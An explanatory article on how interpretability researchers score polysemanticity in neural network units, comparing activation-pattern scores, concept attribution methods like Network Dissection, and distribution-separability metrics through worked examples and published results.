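# Measuring Polysemanticity in Neural Units: Activation Patterns, Concept Attribution Scores and Feature Diversity Metrics

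## What it means for a unit to respond to several concepts

A component of a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The term comes from interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks. Polysemanticity undermines the most direct way to do this, which is to go through the components one at a time and write down what each detects. Researchers have proposed a range of scores for how polysemantic a component is. These scores rest on different ideas of what counts as one thing, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which idea it uses.

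### Units, activations and concepts

A *unit* is the component being scored. It can be a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network (one filter applied at every position of an image), or a latent of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network trained on another network's internal values). For each input, the unit outputs a number, its *activation*. To score a unit, a researcher runs a fixed collection of inputs, the *probe dataset*, through the network and records the activations. A probe dataset of 50,000 images gives 50,000 activations per unit. The inputs with the highest activations, often the top 10 to 50, are the unit's *activating inputs*.

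A *concept* is a property of inputs that a measure treats as one thing, such as "dog face". A unit's activations do not mark where one concept ends and another begins, so each measure has its own rule for separating them, and that rule can determine whether a unit counts as polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated for more than one labelled class. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the top neurons of the language model GPT-2 overlap by more than 60% between the two classes, so many of them are polysemantic by this definition. But positive and negative film reviews share most of their vocabulary, and a neuron that fires only on film titles would also fall in the overlap. If the two classes had been film reviews and recipes, the same neuron would have counted as *monosemantic*, meaning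 that it responds to one concept.

A unit may also seem polysemantic because the researcher lacks the concept it represents. A comment on the LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a model with an internal signal for the entropy of a physical system. Someone who knows little thermodynamics sees the signal rise when the system warms up and again when two separate gases mix, and concludes that it is polysemantic.

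### The cat-and-car unit

The standard documented case is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It argues that the unit is not just detecting something all three share, such as an arrangement of round bright spots, using evidence from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an artificial image step by step to raise the unit's activation. The resulting images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and no subtle shared pattern. Everything in such an image is there because it made the unit fire more, so the images are causal evidence, which a collection of photographs cannot supply. Feature visualisation does not produce a number, however, so someone still has to look at the images and decide that cats and cars are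 unrelated. Polysemanticity scores are attempts to automate that decision.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea of polysemanticity back to work by Nguyen and colleagues in 2016 on *multifaceted* neurons, which fire for many different types of feature, and reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated. The glossary of *Zoom In* also treats polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, a wider class that includes a dog-head detector that works from any angle. Whether features are unrelated can be unclear, even for 4e:55. Cat faces and cat legs are both parts of cats, so a careful person could count two concepts or three.

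Mixed units make a network harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Such neurons also seem to be common. The LessWrong essay cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, since an explanation can also fail because the concept has no short name or because GPT-4 missed it. The essay also cites more direct evidence from Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

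### Why units mix concepts

The leading explanation for units that respond to several concepts is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in small artificial networks. In this account, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a particular pattern across the layer's units. A layer with *m* units can have only *m* directions at right angles to each other, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes some interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The interference rarely does harm if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

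The smallest example has one unit and two features. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, independently of the other, and the unit outputs the first minus the second. A later layer reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second. This fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability *p*². In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the share of each feature's variance that survives is 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), which is about 0.95 at *p* = 0.05 but only 0.57 at *p* = 0.3. One unit can therefore represent two features with little loss when both are rare.

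*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats polysemanticity as a matter of allocation. Each feature receives some fraction of a dimension, and the fractions cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the one-unit example, each feature gets half. Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car feature was spread over units that mostly detect dogs. The network can still recover the dog information later as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

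A neuron can come to respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) studies such networks. Because a network's starting weights are random, one neuron may begin as the best match for two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both matches, especially where it rewards sparse activity. If 256 features each start out closest to one of 1,024 neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is about 32 (256 × 255 / 2 / 1,024). Training separates some of these pairs but not others. The paper's abstract presents this as a second origin of polysemanticity that can operate alongside superposition.

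A neuron may also respond to several concepts because of the calculation the network performs. The LessWrong essay's example is a small network that multiplies two numbers *x* and *y*. One natural method is to approximate (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Some of the neurons then fire when either *x* or *y* is large, so someone who varies one number at a time will call them polysemantic, although the network has two quantities to represent and plenty of room for both. The essay acknowledges that one could equally call *x* + *y* the natural concept, which would make the neurons monosemantic.

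How much each cause contributes in a real trained model is unknown. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured it.

### A crowded layer and a mixed unit

A small calculation shows that measuring superposition is not the same as measuring polysemanticity, even though superposition is the favourite explanation for it.

Elhage and colleagues summarise a layer by its dimensions per feature, *D\** = *m* / ‖*W*‖², where *m* is the number of dimensions. The columns of *W* are the feature directions, and ‖*W*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. This sum roughly counts the features the network represents, because their directions have length close to 1, while those of ignored features have length close to 0. The one-unit example above has *m* = 1 and entries 1 and −1, so *D\** = 1/2, or half a dimension per feature.

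With two units and two features, one feature on each unit, the squared entries sum to 2 and *D\** = 1, so nothing is in superposition and both units are monosemantic. In an illustration, Shi and colleagues rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees. The first unit then outputs 0.71 for one feature and −0.71 for the other, while the second outputs 0.71 for both, so each unit responds to both features. Yet the directions are still at right angles, no information is lost, and *D\** is still exactly 1. The rotation also leaves unchanged every other measure that depends only on the angles and lengths of feature directions, including the packing degree that Shi and colleagues propose, which counts recoverable features per dimension.

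If a layer is in superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has units, at least one unit must carry more than one feature. This does not establish which unit it is or how mixed it is. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, monosemantic and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer, so a single figure for the layer cannot distinguish them. A polysemantic unit also does not prove superposition, as the rotated pair shows.

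Elhage and colleagues argue that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only where the architecture singles out a layer's individual axes, for example by applying an activation function to each one separately. They call this a privileged basis, and scoring individual units requires one. Word embeddings lack a privileged basis because a researcher could rotate the embedding space, adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, and have a model that behaves identically but has entirely different units.

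### Four units that a score should tell apart

A useful polysemanticity score must measure more than the variety of inputs that activate a unit, because four kinds of unit have varied or confusing activating inputs and should be scored differently.

A *mixed unit* fires for two unrelated concepts. For example, unit 4e:55 fires for both cat faces and car fronts. Such a unit should fall at the polysemantic end of any scale.

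The *broad unit* fires for one wide concept, such as animals. Its activating inputs may be a cat, a trout and a parrot, which look no more alike than a cat and a car. If the list of labels has "cat", "fish" and "bird" but no "animal", the unit will appear to respond to three concepts. Testing more inputs can distinguish it from the mixed unit, because an animal unit also fires for horses and beetles, whereas a cat-and-car unit is silent for most other animals and machines. A probe dataset that contains only cats, trout and parrots cannot reveal the difference.

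The *many-appearances unit* responds to a narrow concept that takes different forms. A good example is InceptionV1's dog-head detector, and Olah and colleagues traced how the network builds it. Two mirrored pathways run through several layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later unit responds to both orientations. The wiring combines two separate detectors, as it would in a cat-or-car unit. The dog-head unit is monosemantic only because both of its detectors respond to the same concept, so a score that ignores meaning will have difficulty distinguishing it from the cat-or-car unit. Text presents the opposite problem, since inputs with different meanings can share a word form. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines this confound in individual neurons.

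The last type is the *diffuse unit*, which responds a little to almost everything. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on 512 artificial features, so they knew exactly what each neuron could respond to. Even their most monosemantic networks had a small group of neurons that fired for a large share of the features, and these neurons mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. A diffuse unit is technically polysemantic, but in practice it poses a different problem from a mixed unit, which two short descriptions can explain. No list of concepts explains a diffuse unit, and its top 20 inputs may rank highest only because of tiny differences in activation.

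### Tools that the scores share

Several scores compare inputs by their *embeddings*. An embedding is the vector that a separate pretrained model, the *encoder*, outputs for an input. Common encoders include CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The scores usually compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.8. The similarity depends on the encoder's training, so inputs with similar embeddings may not have similar representations in the network under study.

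A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations of a layer as a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of one *latent*. It often has far more latents than the layer has neurons, and training pushes all but a few of them to zero on any given input. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature, which would undo superposition, but this is not guaranteed, so latents need scoring just as neurons do. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that latents become polysemantic when features often occur together and the autoencoder must reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents.

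*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a unit's activation separates inputs that contain a concept from inputs that do not. It equals the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it, with ties counting half. Suppose two cat pictures give activations of 5 and 1, and two other pictures give 3 and 0. There are four ways to pair a cat picture with one of the others, and the cat picture has the higher activation in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

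Researchers often check a score against human judgement with a *rank correlation*, which compares two orderings of the same units and ignores how far apart the scores are. The usual version, Spearman's, is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If a score ranks five units 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and human judges rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the correlation is 0.8.

### Three families of measure

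The simplest scores use the unit's activations directly. Jermyn and colleagues, for instance, calculate the share of a neuron's total response that goes to its strongest feature, and call the neuron monosemantic if that share exceeds 0.999, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. *Concept attribution scores* also use concept labels from outside the network. Network Dissection, for example, compares a unit's activations with labelled regions of images. *Feature diversity metrics*, such as the clarity and MonoSemanticity scores, need no labels and measure how much the activating inputs differ from one another.

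| Family | What it takes as input | What it treats as one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-pattern scores | The unit's activations, sometimes with a list of known features or classes | One entry on the list; without a list, the shape of the activations stands in for concepts |
| Concept attribution scores | The unit's activations, plus labels or descriptions of the probe inputs | Whatever one label or description covers |
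| Feature diversity metrics | The unit's activating inputs, plus their embeddings from an encoder | Inputs whose embeddings lie close together |

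## Scores from a unit's activation pattern

A researcher can score a unit from its activations alone by sorting the probe inputs into groups, averaging the unit's activation over each group, and summarising how uneven the averages are. For an image classifier, the groups are usually the classes that the network has learned to tell apart, such as "Monarch butterfly" and "school bus". Because the score counts groups, it reflects the number of concepts only to the extent that the groups match them.

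### Three summaries of the same averages

The class selectivity index comes from neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it to artificial networks. They take the highest group mean, *μ*max, and the mean over all the other groups, *μ*rest, and calculate

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*rest) / (*μ*max + *μ*rest).

The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activation in every group and 1 for a unit that is active in only one group. For a convolutional channel, Morcos and colleagues first average the activation over all positions in the image.

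Jermyn and colleagues define the share *r* as the largest response divided by the sum of all responses. They measured responses by presenting each feature alone at full strength. They left negative responses out of the sum because some activation functions give slightly negative outputs when a neuron is inactive. Nobody can present isolated features to a network trained on photographs or text, so the group means have to replace those responses.

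The effective number of concepts uses every group's share instead of only the largest. A group's share is its mean divided by the total of all the groups' means, and the score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. A unit that responds equally to *n* groups and to nothing else scores *n*.

| Unit | Mean activation in five groups | Selectivity | *r* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
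| A | 4, 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.51 |
| B | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.20 |

Unit A's means add up to 8, and the four groups below the top one average 1. Its selectivity is therefore (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, and *r* is 4/8 = 0.5. The shares are 0.5, 0.375, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0. Their squares sum to 0.398, and 1/0.398 is 2.51. Unit B has the same top mean and total, so its selectivity and *r* are the same, but its squared shares sum to 0.3125, which gives 3.20.

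Most people would interpret these means as showing that A responds to two things and B responds to one thing on top of a constant background. Selectivity and *r* don't reflect this difference. The effective number does, but it ranks B as more polysemantic because it counts the background as four weak responses. If the researcher first subtracts each unit's lowest mean, A's effective number stays at 2.51 and B's drops to 1. The ranking therefore depends on whether "no response" means 0 or the unit's resting level, and none of the three formulas specifies which to use.

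Selectivity, *S*, and *r* both depend only on the top mean and the total of the rest. For *K* groups with no negative means, one determines the other: *r* = (1 + *S*) / (1 + *S* + (*K* − 1)(1 − *S*)). Since *r* rises with *S*, the two scores always put units in the same order, which is why they agree here. Their values can still be very different. With five groups, a selectivity of 0.9 means that the top group receives 83% of the total response, but with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the top class receives less than 2%.

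The number of groups matters even more for a mixed unit. A unit that fires equally for two classes and never for anything else has a selectivity of (*K* − 2)/*K*, which is 0.6 with five classes, 0.8 with ten and 0.998 with 1,000, so on ImageNet it would look almost perfectly selective. Its effective number stays at 2 however many classes there are, but that measure is sensitive to faint activity. A unit with a mean of 4 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other 999 has a selectivity of 0.995 and an effective number of about 12. With many groups, selectivity is therefore too lenient, and the effective number is too strict unless the background activity is removed first.

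Units that never fire, or that can go negative, need special handling. Morcos and colleagues note that a dead channel gets a selectivity of 0, the same score as a channel that responds equally to all classes. Negative means can push the index outside its range. For example, a highest class mean of 1 and an average of −0.5 across the other classes give a selectivity of 3.

In the toy networks, there is a clear gap in *r* between kinds of neuron. In one network of 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features each had a single neuron with *r* above 0.999, five had two such neurons, and the other four had neurons with *r* between 0.9 and 0.999. Lowering the cut-off to 0.9 would therefore change little. A network trained on real data may not have such a gap, in which case the number of "monosemantic" units depends heavily on the cut-off. Jermyn and colleagues also found that toy networks trained at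 different learning rates could have equal error but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so the score measures a difference that the error does not.

A high selectivity index does not identify the units that a network depends on most. When Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time in a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the resulting drop in performance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tests how accuracy changes when networks are trained with a penalty that directly lowers the index.

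### The four kinds of unit under these scores

Suppose the five groups are cats, trout, parrots, cars and lorries. Idealised versions of the mixed, broad, many-appearances and diffuse units from the previous section would then score as follows.

| Unit | Cat, trout, parrot, car, lorry | Selectivity | *r* | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: cats and cars | 4, 0, 0, 4, 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 2 |
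| Broad: animals | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Many appearances: cats facing either way | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diffuse | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 5 |

The animal unit is more polysemantic than the cat-and-car unit by all three scores, when it should be less. The groups are interchangeable in the formulas, so the scores don't account for which groups belong together.

The many-appearances unit scores well only because the labels put all cats in one group. If the labels separated left-facing cats from right-facing cats, its effective number would rise to 2, the same as the cat-and-car unit's in the table. Class labels suit this case better than they suit the broad unit, since people usually label objects by kind and not by pose.

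Shares discard the overall strength of the response, which is a problem for the diffuse unit. Means of 0.01 in all five groups give the same three scores as means of 4, so the scores cannot distinguish a unit that barely responds to anything from one that responds strongly to five unrelated concepts.

Group means also conceal how a response varies within a group. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed this with artificial data in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A unit that responds to only one image has a selectivity of 1, the same as a unit that fires for every member of one class. In their opposite example, a unit responds strongly to everything and slightly more to one class. All its top images come from that class, yet its selectivity is only 0.06.

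### Separating whole distributions

Comparing distributions preserves detail that is lost in averages. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose such a score to test whether sparse autoencoder latents are more monosemantic than the neurons they replace.

They began with a simpler count. For each concept, they selected the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation, then calculated the fraction of all selected neurons that appeared on every concept's list. For parts of speech, which they divide into four concepts, the overlap was around 38% among the neurons of the language model Gemma-2-2B and around 18% among the latents of a 16,000-latent autoencoder. For the 14 topics of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopaedia entries, it was almost 9% among the neurons. The two datasets are hard to compare because a neuron must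 appear on 14 lists to count as overlapping for DBpedia, but only four for parts of speech.

Counting every active unit instead of the top 80 works only for latents, because all neurons in the original model are active on all inputs. Fereidouni and colleagues had a more basic objection, that both counts ignore differences in activation values. A neuron on two concepts' lists might respond identically to both, or it might have values near 5 for one and near 20 for the other. It is counted the same way in either case, even though in the second case its activation can be used to tell which concept is present.

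The replacement score starts from the distribution of a unit's activations for each of *k* concepts. Averaging the *k* distributions gives a mixture, *M*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the separate distributions, where entropy measures in bits how unpredictable the activation is:

JSD = *H*(*M*) − (1/*k*) Σ *H*(*f*ᵢ), and separability = √(JSD / log₂ *k*).

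The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically for all concepts, because the mixture is then no more unpredictable than its parts, and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues average the score over a layer's units.

Units A and B show that separability is higher when a unit responds differently to more groups. If each unit gives exactly its mean activation for every input in a group, unit B outputs 4 for a fifth of inputs and 1 for the rest. That mixture has an entropy of 0.72 bits, each group's own distribution has zero entropy, and log₂ 5 is 2.32, so the separability is √(0.72/2.32) = 0.56. Unit A outputs four different values, so its mixture has a higher entropy, 1.92 bits, and its separability is 0.91. A unit with means of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 would have the maximum separability of 1, even though its effective number is 3.33, higher than either A's or B's.

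Separability therefore measures how well a unit's activation identifies the concept, not whether the unit responds to only one. When the concepts are equally common, the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the mutual information between concept and activation. Morcos and colleagues used mutual information as a second measure because, unlike selectivity, it can be high for units that carry information about several classes. In their CIFAR-10 networks, batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations, lowered the channels' selectivity but raised their mutual information.

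Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma-2-2B and to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Besides parts of speech and DBpedia, they used named entities, AG News (news items on four topics) and a dataset of emotions. The table gives layer averages. The Gemma autoencoders in it have roughly 116 and 93 latents active at a time.

| Units | Parts of speech | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
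|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma, 16,000 latents | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma, 65,000 latents | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek latents | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Latents score higher than neurons in every column. Sparser autoencoders also score higher. On AG News, the 16,000-latent autoencoder with 116 active latents scores 0.650, while the one with about 285 scores 0.567.

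The size of the gap is harder to interpret, partly because Fereidouni and colleagues set the score to 1 whenever all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. This rule is sensible, since the formula alone would give a perfect one-concept detector a mediocre score. But it can raise the scores of latents only, because ordinary neurons are active for everything. Without the rule, a simple on-off unit could score at most 0.71 with four concepts and 0.51 with 14, because it carries at most one bit. The DBpedia averages of 0.68 and 0.72 are well above the 14-concept limit. Graded responses, the special rule and noise in distributions estimated from few activations could each account for some of the excess, but their effects can't be separated using a layer average.

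Better evidence that the score is useful comes from experiments on erasing concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to erase one concept at a time by suppressing activations, and measured how much more accuracy fell on the target concept than on the others. Across both models, layers with higher separability allowed more precise erasure, with a correlation of 0.771 for methods that partially suppress activations and 0.657 for setting units to zero. But the data points include both neurons and latents, so some of the correlation may reflect that latents do better on both measures.

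A unit that separates topics well can still respond to more than one of them. Fereidouni and colleagues chose three units because they separate topics clearly. On these units, the activation for a "Business" headline about Microsoft and Dell winning an Air Force software contract lies within the business distribution but shifts towards science and technology, a pattern they describe as polysemantic.

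### Strong activations or the whole range

Many methods use only a unit's strongest activations. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines a class selectivity index this way, which is quite different from the index based on means. It takes the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most and weights each label by the image's activation. The index is 1 if a single class dominates and 0 if every image comes from a different class. Using only the strongest activations is practical because a person can look through 50 images but not 50,000. It also assumes that a unit's weaker activations either mean the same thing as its strong ones or mean nothing.

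*Neurons Speak in Ranges* rejects that assumption. It finds that a neuron's activations for any one concept follow a roughly Gaussian curve, and that different concepts can occupy different parts of the neuron's scale. Fereidouni and colleagues test a method from that work which defines a concept's range as the mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations, enough to contain nearly 99% of a Gaussian. If two concepts have equal spreads, their means must be five standard deviations apart before their ranges separate completely. For example, if the means are 10 and 14 and the standard deviation is 1, the ranges are 7.5 to 12.5 and 11.5 to 16.5, which overlap.

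The erasure experiments give the idea partial support. For AG News, setting the relevant Gemma neurons to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 16.9, while suppressing them only within the target concept's range raised it by 1.0. But the narrower method was no better at sparing the other news topics. Accuracy fell by 0.081 more on the target than on the others with this method, and by 0.096 more with zeroing. On DBpedia and named entities, the two methods had almost the same gap. The perplexity result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an intervention that leaves more activations alone will usually do less general damage, whether or not ranges correspond to concepts.

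*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) examines the lower activations of image networks directly. It builds on *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which describes a neuron by a logical combination of labelled concepts, such as "street OR bridge", but uses only the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to divide all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, then find the best combination of up to three concepts for each range.

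In 93% of 128 units from the image classifier ResNet18, the best description of the lowest range was a generic one such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues regard these activations as unspecialised because untrained networks produce the same kind of description at every range. The proportion of units with generic descriptions fell to 37% in the second range and to 1% or less in the upper three, so specific content begins well below the top 0.5% of activations. In DenseNet161, they examined a layer that can output negative values, and the unspecialised activations were in the middle, near zero. Only 5% of units had an unspecialised lowest range, so strongly negative activations usually had specific descriptions too, which a method limited to the highest activations would miss.

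The concepts found in each activation range differ from unit to unit. One ResNet18 unit responds to streets in every range, in more specific settings as the activation rises. Another matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range. For the top range alone, they cite a figure of 31% from Mu and Andreas. They warn that these judgements are subjective.

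The increase also comes partly from the definition. A unit counts as monosemantic only if the descriptions of all five ranges are related, so each extra range adds another chance to fail. If each range independently had a 31% chance of failing, 84% of units would fail at least once. Real ranges are not independent, and the calculation ignores failures caused by unrelated descriptions in different ranges. Still, it shows that the jump from 31% to 85% does not necessarily mean that lower activations are especially mixed.

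### How far the metrics disagree

Gale and colleagues compared several selectivity metrics on the same units of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They recorded activations for the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels of its last convolutional layer (conv5) and about 5,000 neurons from two later layers (fc6 and fc7). They calculated the selectivity index and *precision*, the share of a unit's 60 or 100 most activating images that belong to one class. The table shows some of the highest-scoring units, with precision calculated from 100 images.

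| Unit | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Neuron fc7.31 has the highest selectivity index of any hidden-layer neuron, but only 11 of the 100 images that activate it most belong to the class it is most selective for. This can happen when a class produces steady, moderate activations while scattered images from other classes produce the strongest ones. In layer fc7, 1,487 of the neurons analysed had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

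Part of the explanation is that, with 1,000 classes, a unit can have a selectivity of 0.9 even when its top class receives under 2% of the response. Gale and colleagues also calculated the index for each unit's second-best class, which confirms this. In fc7 the average was 0.831, only slightly below the 0.848 for the top class. Neuron fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, and the maypole score alone would not show that the two are so close. The most frequent class among the neuron's top images is orangutans.

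Across all units, the correlation between precision and the selectivity index was 0.38. Recall at 95% precision, the proportion of a class that a unit can pick out while keeping false alarms to 5%, had a correlation of 0.30 with precision and 0.09 with the selectivity index. Precision correlated most strongly with the number of different classes in a unit's top 100 images (−0.68), which is unsurprising because both are calculated from the same 100 images.

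Whether neuron fc6.1199 counts as a Monarch butterfly detector depends on the metric. Of its 60 most activating images, 59 are Monarchs, so it passes the usual precision threshold of 0.75. But those 59 are under 5% of the 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs in the dataset, and another 72 do not activate the neuron at all. Gale and colleagues also looked for the activation threshold that best balances including Monarchs against excluding everything else, and report that over 99% of the images above it are not Monarchs.

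That last figure is less bad than it sounds because Monarchs are rare, making up about one image in 580. Even if a neuron fired above its threshold for every Monarch and only 17% of other images, 99% of its firings would be false alarms. The low recall is a stronger reason not to call the neuron a butterfly detector.

Gale and colleagues conclude that precision and the selectivity index are misleading, and recommend measures that count both misses and false alarms. Those measures are good for judging whether a unit detects a given class, but they don't establish whether it is polysemantic. The paper suggests that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If that feature were a particular wing pattern, visible in some Monarch photographs and some pictures of other things, the neuron would miss many Monarchs and raise many false alarms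 while still responding to a single concept that ImageNet doesn't label.

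## Scores from matching a unit to named concepts

A classifier that recognises butterflies and buses may also respond to wing patterns, wheels and fur, but a score based on class labels cannot measure these responses. Concept attribution scores cover more concepts than the classifier's own classes. A researcher takes a probe dataset whose inputs are labelled for hundreds of concepts and calculates how well each concept's label accounts for a unit's activations. Researchers developed these scores mostly to find the single best name for a unit. Measuring polysemanticity also requires counting how many names fit.

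### How Network Dissection scores a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that several later ones build on. The paper merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels are masks that mark the exact pixels showing the concept, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

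For each image, a convolutional channel produces a small grid of activations, one per position. Bau and colleagues score the channel in four steps:

1. They record its activations at every position in every image and choose the threshold that it exceeds at 0.5% of positions.
2. They enlarge each grid to the size of the label masks and turn it into a binary map, which is 1 where the activation reaches the threshold and 0 elsewhere.
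3. For each concept, they calculate the *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the binary map and the concept's mask, divided by the number in at least one of them. They add up both numbers over the dataset before dividing.
4. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, they count the channel as a detector for that concept.

The IoU ranges from 0, when map and mask never overlap, to 1, when they coincide, so a cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If map and mask have the same area, only about 8% of each must overlap to reach it. But the cut-off can exclude a channel that fires only on one concept, because the map always covers about 0.5% of the pixels. If the concept is a colour that fills a quarter of all pixels, such a channel can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.25 = 0.02.

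Bau and colleagues note that a channel can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but they keep only its highest-scoring label. They then count the distinct labels in a layer, which they call unique detectors. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The stable ranking doesn't show that the number of concepts matched to one unit is also stable.

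Researchers checked automatic labels by showing people the 15 image patches that most activated a unit and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that raters accepted 75% of object labels in the last layer but only 39% of texture labels.

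### From one label to a count

The simplest way to get a polysemanticity score from Network Dissection is to count the labels above the cut-off. Suppose we count whole images instead of pixels, and a unit fires on 200 images, of which 110 show dogs, 70 show wheels and 20 show other things. The dataset also has labels for animals and fur.

| Concept | Labelled images | Labelled images that activate the unit | IoU |
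|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 100 | 70 | 70/230 = 0.30 |
| Dog | 400 | 110 | 110/490 = 0.22 |
| Fur | 600 | 105 | 105/695 = 0.15 |
| Animal | 1,500 | 115 | 115/1,585 = 0.07 |

A one-label method would classify this unit as a wheel detector because the unit responds to 70% of the wheels but only 28% of the dogs, even though more of its activating images show dogs.

The count is four concepts with a cut-off of 0.04 and one with a cut-off of 0.25. A cut-off of 0.2 gives the two concepts that most people would name, but a researcher who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to choose that cut-off.

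The count of four is too high because "animal" and "fur" mostly describe the same dogs. One way to merge such labels is to remove the images that the best label explains and score the other labels on the remaining images. If no image shows both a dog and a wheel, removing the wheel images leaves 130 that activate the unit, and dog scores 110/420 = 0.26. Removing the dog images too leaves 20. Five of these show other animals, out of 1,100 such images in the dataset, so animal scores less than 0.01. If all the furry images that activate the unit are of dogs, fur scores 0 and the count falls to two, wheel and dog.

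This procedure also works for a broad unit if the list includes the broad label. If a unit fires evenly on 200 of the 1,500 animals, "animal" scores 0.13 and "dog" scores 0.10. "Animal" therefore comes first and covers every activating image, leaving none for the narrower labels.

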